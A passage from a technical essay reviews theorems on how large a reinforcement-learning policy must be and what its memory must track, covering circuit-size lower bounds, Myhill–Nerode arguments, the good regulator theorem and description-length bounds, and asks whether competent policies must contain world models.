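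*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans as a trade of space for time, since a robot that stores reactions to whole classes of situations can respond faster. A rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989), distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from caches, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. The two sides disagreed about whether the tasks robots face are more like arbitrary functions or more like stacking blocks, not about the arithmetic, and one block-stacking program couldn't settle that disagreement.

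### An interactive proof as an environment

Allender, Arora and colleagues, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002), showed that some simply described environments have no small circuit for a good policy, if a standard assumption of complexity theory is true. Researchers already knew that finding the best policy for a factored MDP is hard, but this left open whether good policies could be small, because an object can be hard to find and still be small. For example, a colouring of a network's points with three colours so that no linked points match is a short list, even though finding it may take a very long search.

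The theorem involves two classes of yes-or-no problems. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long the computer runs. P/poly contains the problems that circuits of similarly limited size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. These circuits only have to exist, and there may be no practical way to find them. Complexity theorists widely believe that some PSPACE problems are outside P/poly, but nobody has proved it.

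The construction also uses a kind of interactive proof called an Arthur–Merlin game. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, tries to convince Arthur that the answer to a problem is yes. Arthur has limited time and can toss coins. In the colouring problem, for example, he might pick a link at random and ask Merlin for the colours at its two ends. Every PSPACE problem has been proved to have a game of this type in which Merlin has a strategy that makes Arthur accept if the true answer is yes, and Arthur almost certainly rejects if it is no, whatever Merlin replies.

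Allender and colleagues turn such a game into an MDP.

1. Choose a PSPACE problem that is outside P/poly, and take Arthur's program for inputs of n bits.
2. Let the state be everything in Arthur's computer at a given moment, written as a string of bits. Each bit is one variable of the MDP.
3. Let the actions be 0 and 1. When it is Merlin's turn to send a bit, the action is that bit. When Arthur is tossing a coin or calculating, the action makes no difference.
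4. Give a reward of 1 if Arthur accepts and 0 otherwise.

The policy plays Merlin. Its maximum expected reward equals the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin plays perfectly. The environment is factored because, in one step of a simple computer, each bit's new value depends on only a few neighbouring bits and the machine's internal state. The question put to Merlin is part of the starting state, so a single policy must handle all 2^n possible questions.

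Suppose a polynomial-size circuit earned a reasonable fraction of the best reward, say at least 1/n^3. Then a slightly larger circuit could answer the original problem. Given a question, it would play the game many times, simulating Arthur and using the policy's circuit for Merlin's replies, and answer yes if Arthur ever accepted. When the answer is yes, each game has at least about a 1/n^3 chance of succeeding, so some multiple of n^3 games will almost certainly include a success. When the answer is no, even a perfect Merlin would almost never succeed. This circuit uses random coin tosses, but by a standard result, a fixed circuit of about the same size can replace it. The problem would then be in P/poly, which contradicts step 1.

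So if PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, then for infinitely many values of n, no polynomial-size circuit comes within any polynomial factor of the best reward in these MDPs. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, Allender and colleagues extend this to policies that fall short by an exponential factor. They also note that in some of these problems, every small policy does badly from a sizeable share of the states, not just a few unusual ones.

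A good policy for these environments still has a short program. It can try every message Merlin might send, average over Arthur's possible coin tosses, and choose the bit with the best expected outcome. This search needs only a modest amount of memory, but it takes exponential time because the number of continuations is exponential. If its assumption is right, the theorem rules out a small circuit for these environments, whereas one for perfect play in chess might still be found. The theorem doesn't give a particular n at which circuits become unmanageable, so it can't be used to calculate the size of a policy for a specific environment.

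### A formula drawn at random

Liberatore (2002) independently obtained a related result in *The Size of MDP Factored Policies*, using an environment that is easier to picture. The first actions draw a random logical formula, which is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x5". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its n variables makes every clause true. The agent can then declare the formula unsatisfiable and receive a reward of 1, or declare it satisfiable. If it declares the formula satisfiable, the environment picks an assignment at random and gives a reward of 2 × 2^n if that assignment satisfies the formula.

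If k assignments satisfy the formula, the gamble succeeds with probability k/2^n, so its expected reward is 2k. That is at least 2 for a satisfiable formula and 0 for an unsatisfiable one. Declaring the formula unsatisfiable earns a guaranteed reward of 1, so an optimal policy has to determine correctly whether each possible formula is satisfiable. Deciding satisfiability is the best-known NP-complete problem, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. If every such MDP had an optimal policy with a polynomial-size circuit, the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

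But a trivial policy can be nearly optimal here. With ten variables, the construction draws 8,000 clauses, and any given assignment makes each one true with probability 7/8. The expected number of satisfying assignments is about 10^−461, so a policy that always declares the formula unsatisfiable loses almost nothing on average. Liberatore's theorem excludes small circuits only for perfect policies. The theorem of Allender and colleagues also excludes them for policies that are far from perfect, which makes it more relevant to claims about trained systems, because nobody expects those to be perfect.

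Liberatore concludes, much as Ginsberg does, that an agent can't always work out an entire policy beforehand and then follow it with little computation. When it can't, it can either settle for a worse policy of manageable size or choose one action at a time, observing each result before calculating the next. The second option makes each decision as hard as finding the best achievable reward.

### A policy with two million pieces

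These theorems rely on unproven assumptions about complexity. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a gap without such assumptions, but only for a more restricted way of writing policies. The state s in their environment is a number from 0 up to 1. A whole number H, larger than 3, sets how far ahead rewards matter, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ = 1 − 1/H.

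There are two actions:

- Action 0 doubles s and drops any whole part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4.
- Action 1 does the same but also adds 2^(−H).

For each action, the graph of the next state against the current state consists of at most three straight segments. The reward is 1 if the state s is at least one half and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for taking action 1.

The best policy is easiest to see when s is written in binary. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. The agent is rewarded whenever the first digit is 1. Action 1 changes the digit that was in place H + 1, which reaches the front H steps later.

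Suppose H = 4 and s = 0.10110 in binary (0.6875), so the fifth digit is 0. Action 0 leads to 0.0110, and action 1 leads to 0.0111, whose extra 1 reaches the front four steps after the decision. With γ = 0.75, the discounted reward for that 1 is 0.75^4, or about 0.32. This exceeds the penalty for action 1, about 0.21, so action 1 is better. If the fifth digit were already 1, action 1 would gain nothing. Dong and colleagues prove that, even with carries between digits, the best policy is to choose action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0.

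As s increases from 0 to 1, that digit flips back and forth many times, so the policy's graph has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and 2,097,152 for H = 20. The networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and a network with a single hidden layer of d units can produce at most d + 1 pieces. Such a network would need about two million units to reproduce the policy exactly for H = 20.

Even to earn 92% of the optimal reward, a policy of this piecewise kind needs at least on the order of e^(cH)/H pieces, where c is a positive constant. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore can't reach 92% for every H if its width grows only polynomially in H.

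Planning reduces what the policy has to store. Suppose the policy uses the dynamics to look k steps ahead, then uses a stored function to estimate the value of continuing from there. Dong and colleagues show that a stored function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough for optimal behaviour. A simple search has to compare 2^k sequences of actions, so each extra step of lookahead halves the storage and doubles the number of sequences to compare. With H = 20, for example, a policy that looks 10 steps ahead compares 1,024 sequences, and a stored function with 2,048 pieces is enough.

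| Steps of lookahead | Pieces in the stored function | Action sequences to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65,536 | 32 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 64 | 32,768 |

A compact policy can work here without containing or consulting a model, even though this seems to be a clear case where it would need one. The rule "choose action 1 if digit H + 1 is 0" is one line long. If the state arrives as binary digits, a circuit can compute the action with a single NOT gate attached to the right digit. The circuit makes no predictions and contains no description of the dynamics. The two million pieces come from describing the policy with straight lines. Deeper networks also do better, because the maximum number of pieces can multiply with each layer. A claim about a policy's size therefore has to specify the language used to describe the policy.

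Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random one-dimensional environments of this type, with dynamics of at most four pieces, and calculated the best policy for each over a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the policy had more than 100 pieces. With a second generator designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% had policies with more than 1,000 pieces. So randomly generated environments with simple dynamics can also have complicated best policies, although how often they do depends heavily on how the environments are generated.

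In one of these environments, a standard learning algorithm called DQN failed to get close to the optimal reward even with 16,384 hidden units and a million training runs. Adding three steps of lookahead brought it close to optimal. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited range of functions the network can express. But a network of that width has ample room for the best policy, which had only 765 pieces. DQN learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking each action in each state, rather than learning the policy directly, and the optimal Q-function had about 40,000 pieces. The experiment therefore shows that the Q-function was hard to learn, but is weaker evidence that the policy was too large.

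### Knowing what to do and knowing how well it will go

The difference between a policy and a value function also matters for two later papers that measure size with circuits. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) considers circuits of constant depth, meaning that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the size of the input, and each gate may have any number of inputs.

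The paper's introductory example has a state of n bits. Each action flips two bits, and the agent gets a reward whenever all the bits are 0. A small circuit of constant depth can compute both the reward and the next state. But flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only from a state with an even number of 1s. Any circuit for the value function would therefore also reveal whether the number of 1s is even, which is the parity function. A theorem from 1984 shows that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can't compute parity.

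However, a good policy for this environment is very simple. It flips the first two 1s, and once all the bits are 0 it selects the same position twice, which leaves them unchanged. A small circuit of constant depth can do this. If the number of 1s is odd, no policy can get a reward, so this one doesn't need to compute whether it will succeed.

Zhu and colleagues prove the same kind of gap between the model and the Q-function for a broader class called majority MDPs. They also trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, on five simulated robotics tasks. In every task, the networks approximated the Q-function much less accurately than the next state or the reward. The target Q-functions came from agents that were themselves neural networks, so larger networks could evidently represent them, and the result concerns which functions are hard for small networks.

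Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the gap for majority MDPs is not very significant, because networks with a fixed number of layers can compute those value functions. They construct MDPs with wider gaps and, unlike Zhu and colleagues, also examine the policy.

In one of their environments, the state contains a logical formula like those in Liberatore's construction. The agent can give up immediately for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one at a time and receive 1 if the result satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. A small circuit of constant depth can compute each transition and reward. Choosing the best first action is NP-complete, because the agent should give up exactly when no assignment works. Under the usual assumptions, no small circuit can make this choice correctly for all formulas. But an agent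 that always gives up receives at least half the best possible reward on every formula. Like Liberatore's example, this one is hard only if the policy has to be close to perfect.

In another environment, the state contains a diagram of a logical circuit whose gates have not yet been evaluated. Each action evaluates one gate, and the agent receives a reward if the circuit's final output is 1. The best policy is as simple as the model, since it only has to evaluate the gates in a suitable order. The value function is much harder to represent, because predicting the reward at the start requires working out the output of the whole circuit. Feng and Zhong suggest that models may be the easiest to represent, followed by policies and then value functions.

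### Complex worlds with simple policies

That hierarchy doesn't hold in general. Dong and colleagues point out that the dynamics can be much more complex than the Q-function if parts of the state are arbitrarily hard to predict but don't affect the reward. For example, the coffee-delivering robot might work beside a window, so that its observations include the traffic outside. A complete model of its environment would have to predict the cars, but a policy for delivering coffee can ignore them.

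Blockhead does something similar when it clears a pile without recording what was in it. The case is even simpler when one action is always best. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) mentions the policy of always executing the same action, which is tiny as a circuit but exponentially large as a table. The circuit stays tiny however complicated the environment becomes.

These cases limit what we can infer from a policy being compact and competent. A policy may be compact because it describes its environment efficiently or because it leaves much of it out. If most of the environment doesn't affect which action is right, a policy can be so much smaller than any complete world model that it can't contain one. At most it could contain a model of the parts that matter to its task. Sometimes, as with the row of bits, it doesn't even need to represent whether success is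 possible.

### Compact competence as evidence about the environment

The negative results show that in some environments every good policy needs a huge circuit. If a circuit of modest size does well in an environment, that environment is not one of them, and its right actions must have some order that a circuit of that size can exploit. That order is a property of the task, which includes the states where the agent usually starts and the form of its observations. For example, a good policy for the one-dimensional environment is extremely complicated to express as a shallow network that receives s as a number, but trivial to express as a circuit that receives the digits of s.

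Real tasks may often have good policies that are compact. Dong and colleagues looked for realistic environments whose optimal Q-functions were too complex for a large network to represent, and found none. They tried a simulated humanoid, a robot hand turning a cube and several tasks for a robot arm. With enough training data, networks without a planner matched the best known performance, and adding a planner only made learning faster. The best known performance may still be well below the best possible, so there could be better policies that are too large for any of these networks.

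The choice of measure also changes which policies would pass Altair's filter for performance and size. In an environment built from an interactive proof, a limit on description length would keep the short program that searches every continuation, which is plainly a planner, but a limit on circuit size would remove it. If the required performance were high and n large, the circuit-size filter might leave no policies at all, and any statement about what every remaining policy contains would be vacuously true. A theorem that uses circuit size therefore has to be restricted to environments where small, good circuits exist, and part of the structure it shows in the policies could come from that restriction.

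A neural network that performs a fixed amount of computation for each decision is limited in circuit size, so it can run the exhaustive search that makes short programs so powerful only over a short horizon. If such a network acts well across a vast range of situations, there must be a way to get from observations to good actions with less computation than searching through every consequence. That method could use a factored model and a little planning, but Blockhead's routine and the single NOT gate also need little computation, and neither predicts anything.

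## What must a policy with limited memory keep track of?

Limits on program length and circuit size allow many designs. Results about memory are more specific, because they identify particular past experiences that a competent policy must distinguish.

Suppose a policy enters a corridor and sees a red or a green light. It then passes any number of identical blank cells until it reaches a junction, where it should turn left if the light was red and right if it was green. The junction looks the same in both cases. The policy can reliably turn correctly only if its internal state still depends on the colour of the light.

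### Histories that must lead to different states

At each step, a machine's internal state and its new observation determine its action and its next state. If two histories leave the machine in the same state, it will respond identically to whatever follows. So if the same continuation calls for different actions after two histories, the machine must be in a different state after each history, or it will act wrongly in at least one case.

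This argument comes from the theory of automata, which are simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem* (Barrington, 2013) calls two strings distinguishable if some string can be added to the end of both so that the automaton should accept one result and reject the other. For a policy, histories replace strings, and actions replace accepting and rejecting.

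This gives a lower bound on memory. If a task has k histories that are all distinguishable from one another, the policy needs at least k internal states, or log2 k bits. The corridor has two such histories, so the policy needs one bit, however long the corridor is. Suppose instead that there are ten lights at the entrance and ten junctions, and the correct turn at each junction depends on a different light. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of lights. Any two patterns differ in at least one light, so they require different turns at one or more junctions. The policy therefore needs 1,024 states, or ten bits, when it reaches the first junction.

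When a task specifies the right action after every history, a machine can match the bound exactly by having one state for each class of indistinguishable histories. When an observation arrives, the machine moves to the state for the extended history's class. This state is the same whichever history in the original class is extended. If some continuation separated two of the extended histories, then putting the new observation in front of that continuation would separate the two original histories, which are indistinguishable.

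*Notes on the Myhill-Nerode Theorem* gives the example of deciding whether a row of a's has even length. The even rows form one class and the odd rows form the other, so the smallest machine for the task has two states. Other tasks have infinitely many classes, and no finite machine can perform them without error. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, states that a finite automaton can perform a task exactly when the task has finitely many classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class.

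Every larger machine with the same behaviour maps onto this smallest one. Each state that a correct machine can reach belongs to exactly one class of histories, because all histories that lead to the same state are indistinguishable. The transitions also match, because an observation that takes the machine from one state to another takes the first state's class to the second's. For example, a wasteful corridor policy might count the blank cells up to 100 and have separate states for "red, 17 cells" and "red, 18 cells". Ignoring the count merges its states into the two it needs. Any two smallest machines with the same behaviour differ only in the names of their states.

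Policies often have to meet weaker requirements than automata do, because some histories never occur and several actions may be equally good. In the corridor, the correct turn is undefined until the policy has seen a light. One two-state policy could start in its "green" state and switch if the light is red, while another could start in "red" and switch if the light is green. Both work and are as small as possible, but they aren't relabelled copies of each other, since they would turn different ways if there were no light. The lower bound still holds, but the smallest machine may not be unique.

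### Policies that make some mistakes

The bound so far applies to machines that never err and never act at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version for policies that can err and can act at random. It defines a policy's regret as the fraction of the best possible success rate that the policy fails to achieve.

Suppose the light in the corridor is right only 90% of the time, and a policy is in the same internal state after red as after green. It then turns left with the same probability q in both cases. It succeeds with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) after red and 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) after green. Whatever q is, these average 0.5. The best possible success rate is 0.9, so the policy's shortfall is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%.

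In general, suppose the event being bet on has a probability at least γ above one half after one history and at least γ below one half after another, so the two histories call for opposite bets. A policy that merges them has an average shortfall of at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). If γ is 0.4, as in the corridor, a policy with an overall shortfall of 1% can confuse such histories in only about 2% of the cases tested. The result restricts the policy only where the right bet is fairly clear. If the light were right 51% of the time, ignoring it would add almost nothing to the shortfall.

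Nayebi also recovers a form of uniqueness. Two policies' memories agree, up to a relabelling, on the tested histories if both policies' shortfalls approach zero on the same tests, the tests cover every difference between confident bets, and neither memory makes any further distinctions. Without the last condition, one policy could also be counting cells, and its memory would then differ from the other's.

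### Finite automata in endless environments

Winter Cross's theorem in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* is, like Altair's proposal, an attempt to infer a policy's structure from its performance. Cross uses the setting of the 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues but lets the environment grow without end, with each stage containing all the earlier ones. A policy's performance at stage n is the sum of its success probabilities over every combination of starting state and goal. Its robustness is the rate at which this sum grows with n.

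For example, suppose stage n contains every maze with up to n junctions in a row. A red light at a junction means that the left turn is correct, and a green light means that the right turn is correct. A wrong turn leads to a dead end, and the goal is to get from the entrance to the exit. Stage 20 contains 2,097,150 mazes. A policy that always turns left solves 20 of them, one of each length, while a policy that turns left at red and right at green solves them all.

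A finite table with a default action can list only finitely many combinations of starting state and goal. In all others it uses the default throughout, so its performance obeys

perf(table, n) ≤ C + perf(default, n),

where C is a constant. A table with a billion entries could solve many more mazes than its default action alone, but its advantage would stop growing at some stage. A policy that outgrows every default action is therefore not a table.

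The policy therefore takes at least two actions in infinitely many situations each. If it took only one action in infinitely many situations, a finite table could list the situations for all the others, with that action as the default. Cross models the policy as a finite automaton that reads the history and goal as a string of symbols and stops in a state labelled with an action. A finite automaton must revisit states to process arbitrarily long strings, so for each of the two actions, some paths go around a cycle before ending at that action.

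Cross's proof shows that arbitrarily long looping paths lead to each of the two actions. Cross concludes that the automaton has at least two distinct cycles, but this is true only on a loose reading of "distinct". An automaton that turns left after an even number of symbols and right after an odd number can alternate between two states, so both actions depend on one loop, entered or left at different points.

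Comparing growth rates also misses some cases where a policy is clearly better than any table. If a default action succeeded in half of all situations, a perfect policy would do only twice as well, so its performance would grow at the same rate. The inequality above would still rule out a table, because the perfect policy's lead over the default would grow without limit.

A policy needs very little structure to satisfy the theorem. The maze rule satisfies it with two states that record only the latest light. Cross acknowledges that such loops are far from enough to make a policy an agent, and describes the result as a starting point. The theorem extends to automata with an unlimited stack for storage, and to a single finite environment with an ever-growing set of goals. If the set of goals is fixed, however, a table can come arbitrarily close to the optimum in any one finite environment.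 Cross suggests that stronger assumptions about the environment might allow a proof that policies contain world models or search processes.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim that successful control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must model the system it regulates. They added that a brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

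Their theorem involves three variables. S is what happens in the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S is the movements of the bird and the gun, R is the events in the hunter's brain, and Z is the possible results of the shot. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, which makes the outcomes as predictable as possible.

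According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each system event, so R = h(S) for some function h.

1. Suppose that after some event s the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z1 and sometimes one that leads to z2.
2. Shift a little probability from the less common of these outcomes to the more common one. If they are equally common, shift it either way. The distribution of outcomes becomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal.
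3. An optimal regulator may therefore vary its response to s only among responses that lead to the same outcome.
4. Pick one of those responses and always use it. The outcomes don't change, and the regulator now has a fixed response to s.

Conant and Ashby use simplicity only in the last step of their argument, where it means the absence of pointless randomness. Simplicity in this sense is unrelated to program length, circuit size or memory. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, but regard all of them as unnecessarily complex.

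The paper's proof establishes much less than the word "model" in its title suggests. The abstract describes the regulator as isomorphic with the system, but the proof provides only a function from system events to responses, which may assign the same response to every event. By this standard, the grid's table of 100 million moves is a model of the grid, since it gives one move for each position and goal. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that copies its input would also count, and calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading on any mathematics paper he has seen. In a discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024), Harwood agreed that the theorem "has nothing to do with modelling".

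Low entropy also differs from success in the ordinary sense. Harwood's example is a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F, which would count as a good regulator because the temperature hardly varies. A commenter objected that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary thermostats, because they measure the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not the weather that disturbs it. Harwood replied that time can be divided into steps, so that the temperature at one step becomes an input at the next. Conant and Ashby had claimed that their theorem covers such devices, although they considered them primitive because they react only after the temperature has changed. Dividing time into steps makes the theorem applicable but doesn't give the thermostat a model of the weather, since it only has to switch the heat on below one temperature and off above another.

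Some later versions of the theorem replace this notion of simplicity with program length. Others concern only whether an observer could interpret a regulator as having a model.

### Acting on incomplete information

Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system exactly. Wentworth instead gives it an observation X, which may leave the state S uncertain. The observation determines a posterior distribution P(S | X), the probability of each possible state given that observation. Wentworth also replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the regulator's goal. Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

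If two observations give the same posterior, the same action is best after both. An optimal regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly therefore acts identically in both cases. It behaves as if it calculated the posterior and based its action on that alone, but it might do neither internally.

Wentworth was unsure whether this result also holds when the aim is to minimize entropy. When maximizing expected utility, one can find the best action for each observation separately, but this doesn't work when minimizing entropy. Suppose a regulator receives one of two equally likely observations and can produce heads or tails after either. Whichever it chooses, the outcome is predictable given the observation. But if it produces heads after one observation and tails after the other, the overall outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss.

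Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves that the result does hold for entropy. Suppose a regulator that observes x takes action a with probability p and action b otherwise, while its behaviour after all other observations stays fixed. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the distributions it would get by always choosing a at x and by always choosing b. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and it is higher if the parts differ. So always taking one of the two actions does at least as well as randomizing, and strictly better unless both lead to the same distribution. Much the same reasoning applies when the regulator takes different actions after two observations with the same posterior.

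Harwood's version also allows the outcome to depend partly on chance, and drops the assumption that the best distribution of outcomes is unique. Harwood stresses that the theorem concerns behaviour, and that the original theorem and both of these extensions show nothing about a regulator's internal structure except that it can produce that behaviour.

### Remembering before the task is known

Wentworth gets from behaviour to memory by making information arrive in two stages. The regulator first observes X and stores some summary of it, M. It then receives a second input, Y, which determines the task, and must choose its action from M and Y alone. Under four conditions, M has to carry exactly the posterior distribution P(S | X):

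- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- X is no longer available when Y arrives, so anything the regulator needs from X must be in M.
- M contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The tasks are varied enough that, for any two observations with different posteriors, at least one task has different best actions after them.

To keep the proof short, Wentworth assumes that there is only one optimal way to behave. If two observations have different posteriors, some task requires different actions after them, so M must differ. This is why the policy had to distinguish red from green in the corridor. If two observations have the same posterior, the same actions are best in every task, so distinguishing them would waste memory. M is therefore the same for two observations exactly when their posteriors are the same.

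A second corridor shows that what a policy must keep track of depends on the variety of its tasks. A treasure worth 1 lies to the left or the right of the junction, with equal probability. On the way to the junction, the policy sees eleven flashes, each on the left or the right. Each flash is on the treasure's side with probability 3/4, independently of the others. There are 2^11 = 2,048 possible sequences of flashes.

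Every flash multiplies the odds in favour of its side by three, so the posterior depends only on which side has more flashes and by how many. A lead of one gives that side odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. A lead of three gives 27 to 1, or about 96%. With eleven flashes, there are twelve possible leads, from eleven on the left to eleven on the right. The table gives the number of groups of sequences that an optimal policy must distinguish when it reaches the junction.

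| Options at the junction | What the memory must distinguish | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left or right | which side is ahead | 2 |
| Turn, or take a sure prize that is always worth 0.9 | left ahead by at least three, right ahead by at least three, or neither | 3 |
| Turn, or take a sure prize whose value the policy learns only at the junction | the exact lead | 12 |

A policy with a single task doesn't need to keep the posterior in memory. If it only has to choose which way to turn, it can treat a lead of one and a lead of eleven the same way. If it can be offered prizes of every possible value, it has to distinguish those leads, because a prize of 0.9 is worth taking when the chance of finding the treasure is 75% but not when finding it is almost certain. Distinguishing all twelve groups, though, is necessary only if some prizes fall within very narrow ranges. Leads of nine and eleven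 call for different choices only when the prize is worth between about 0.99995 and 0.999994, and a policy that confused them would lose almost nothing.

Evidence still to come can force a policy to keep track of more, just as a variety of tasks can. After five flashes, with six to come, there are six possible leads. For any two of them, some sequence of the remaining flashes would put the left ahead in one case and the right ahead in the other. So even a policy that only has to choose which way to turn must keep all six leads distinct, and it can discard the exact lead only later.

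Nayebi finds the same need for variety when recovering probabilities from a policy's bets. An even bet shows only whether the policy acts as if an event is more or less likely than not. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments with different probabilities but the same best even bets, so even an optimal policy's choices can't distinguish them. Offering the policy choices between a bet on the event and lotteries with various known probabilities solves the problem. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, an optimal policy's choices reveal the event's probability to within 0.05.

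Readers of Wentworth's post proposed applying the theorem to neural networks, with the training data as X, the weights as M, and the inputs received after training as Y. One reader concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. Wentworth agreed with most of the reasoning, but added that each application would require deciding carefully what counts as the system, the memory and the inputs. The conditions of optimality and minimal memory are also doubtful here, because trained networks are rarely optimal and ordinary training doesn't force the weights to hold as little information as possible. If the weights contained far more than the posterior, the first half of the proof would still apply, but only to distinctions that some task makes necessary. The theorem also concerns only what M contains, so it doesn't show that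 a network would use its model.

### Prediction requires more distinctions than action

Computational mechanics, a branch of complexity science, groups histories by what can be predicted from them. Two histories belong to the same causal state if each possible future has the same probability after either one. Causal states are therefore the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no information about the future. *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield's commentary on Conant and Ashby's paper, connects their work to this field.

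For a system that acts, the definition of causal states has to compare futures under each possible course of action. At the junction in the treasure corridor, the twelve leads are then twelve causal states, because each gives a different probability of finding the treasure on the left. A policy needs only two internal states there, because it only has to choose which way to turn. The difference can be much larger, as with the coffee-delivering robot beside a window. Its causal states would reflect everything its past observations indicate about the coming traffic, while the smallest good policy would ignore the traffic.

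A policy's memory needs to match the causal states only if its tasks depend on every difference in what it could predict. Nayebi makes the point more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must preserve a distinction its goals never test.

### What the memory bounds leave open

These results show which histories a policy must distinguish, but not how it must represent them. A policy in the treasure corridor could store its lead as a number, a row of tally marks or a probability. In the corridor with ten lights, it could store the 1,024 states as ten separate switches, one for each light, or as 1,024 arbitrary labels. Both give the same smallest machine, which is unique only up to the names of its states. The fifth premise of the compactness argument concerns this difference, since only the ten switches form a factored representation. In the comments on his post, Wentworth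 similarly distinguished a regulator's model that mirrors the structure of its environment from one that merely has the same input-output behaviour, and considered the mirroring question more promising.

A posterior over states also describes a single moment, while a world model must include what follows from each action. The policy that only has to turn can keep a running count, adding one for each flash on the left and subtracting one for each flash on the right. The same policy is optimal whether the flashes are accurate 60% or 99% of the time, so it doesn't need to contain their reliability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which every state of an environment produces the same observation. The optimal policies then don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover those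 probabilities from the policies.

These bounds have no effect in the grid with walls, where even the full table needs only one internal state, because any information about the walls is in the fixed rule that selects each move. They would matter if the walls changed from one run to the next and the policy toured the grid before receiving any goals. Suppose two layouts differ only in whether a wall separates two neighbouring cells. If the policy is in one of those cells and its goal is the other, moving straight across is right in one layout and wrong in the other. A policy that is always correct would therefore have to enter a different internal state for each layout. Its memory would then contain enough information to predict the result of every move, which would make it a world model in the sense of information. But the policy could have used the tour to work out all 100 million moves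 and then stored only those. Its memory would still identify every wall, but the policy would choose each move by looking it up.

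## What does a short program for a policy reveal about its contents?

Description length can measure how much information about unchanging walls the grid policy contains, which memory bounds can't. Two inequalities relate K(policy), the description length of all a policy's choices, to K(environment), the description length of its environment.

### A bound from planning and a bound from recovery

Anyone who has a description of an environment and a planner can run the planner on the description and obtain a policy. A program that does this contains both parts, so

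K(policy) ≤ K(environment) + K(planner) + c.

Here c is the length of the instructions that join the parts, which depends on the programming language but not on the environment. The planner must break ties between equally good actions by a fixed rule, because a policy that chose arbitrarily among them would need extra bits to record its choices. Running time doesn't count toward a program's length, so this planning bound holds even in environments where no small circuit acts well.

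Now suppose that some fixed procedure can work out the environment from the policy's choices. The shortest program for the policy, followed by that procedure, then describes the environment, so

K(environment) ≤ K(policy) + K(procedure) + c.

This recovery bound sets a minimum on how much information the policy contains. Unlike the planning bound, it depends on the policy's goals. If the coffee-delivering robot ignores the traffic outside its window, no procedure can recover the traffic from its choices.

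### Recovering the walls from the moves

We can recover the grid's whole layout from an optimal policy by testing each of the 19,800 borders between neighbouring cells. To test a border, we put the policy in one cell and make the other its goal. The policy steps straight across exactly when there is no wall, because a step into a wall would leave it where it was. A program that loops through the borders might take a few hundred bits.

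How many bits the layout itself needs depends on how predictable the walls are. Suppose each possible wall is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The information per border is then

−0.1 log2 0.1 − 0.9 log2 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits,

which comes to about 9,300 bits for 19,800 borders. Only about a quarter of such layouts leave every cell reachable from every other, but excluding the rest lowers the total by only about twenty bits. An optimal policy must therefore contain about 9,300 bits, apart from the small correction for the length of the procedure. The table of moves is about 21,500 times as long, at 200 million bits. A few lucky layouts have much shorter descriptions, such as the one with no walls at all, but nearly all of them need within a few hundred bits of the average.

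If all its moves are right, the policy that stores a map of goal regions for each cell contains the wall layout in the sense of information, because 19,800 questions are enough to recover every wall. The same is true of the full table of moves, because the recovery bound applies to behaviour.

The procedure relies on the policy being right when the position and goal are neighbouring cells. These cases make up only 39,600 of the 100 million pairs of position and goal, or 0.04%. A policy could be right about the other 99.96% and wrong about every pair the procedure uses. Someone might still infer many walls from the policy's longer routes, but that would take a different procedure and a separate proof.

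### Extracting probabilities from choices

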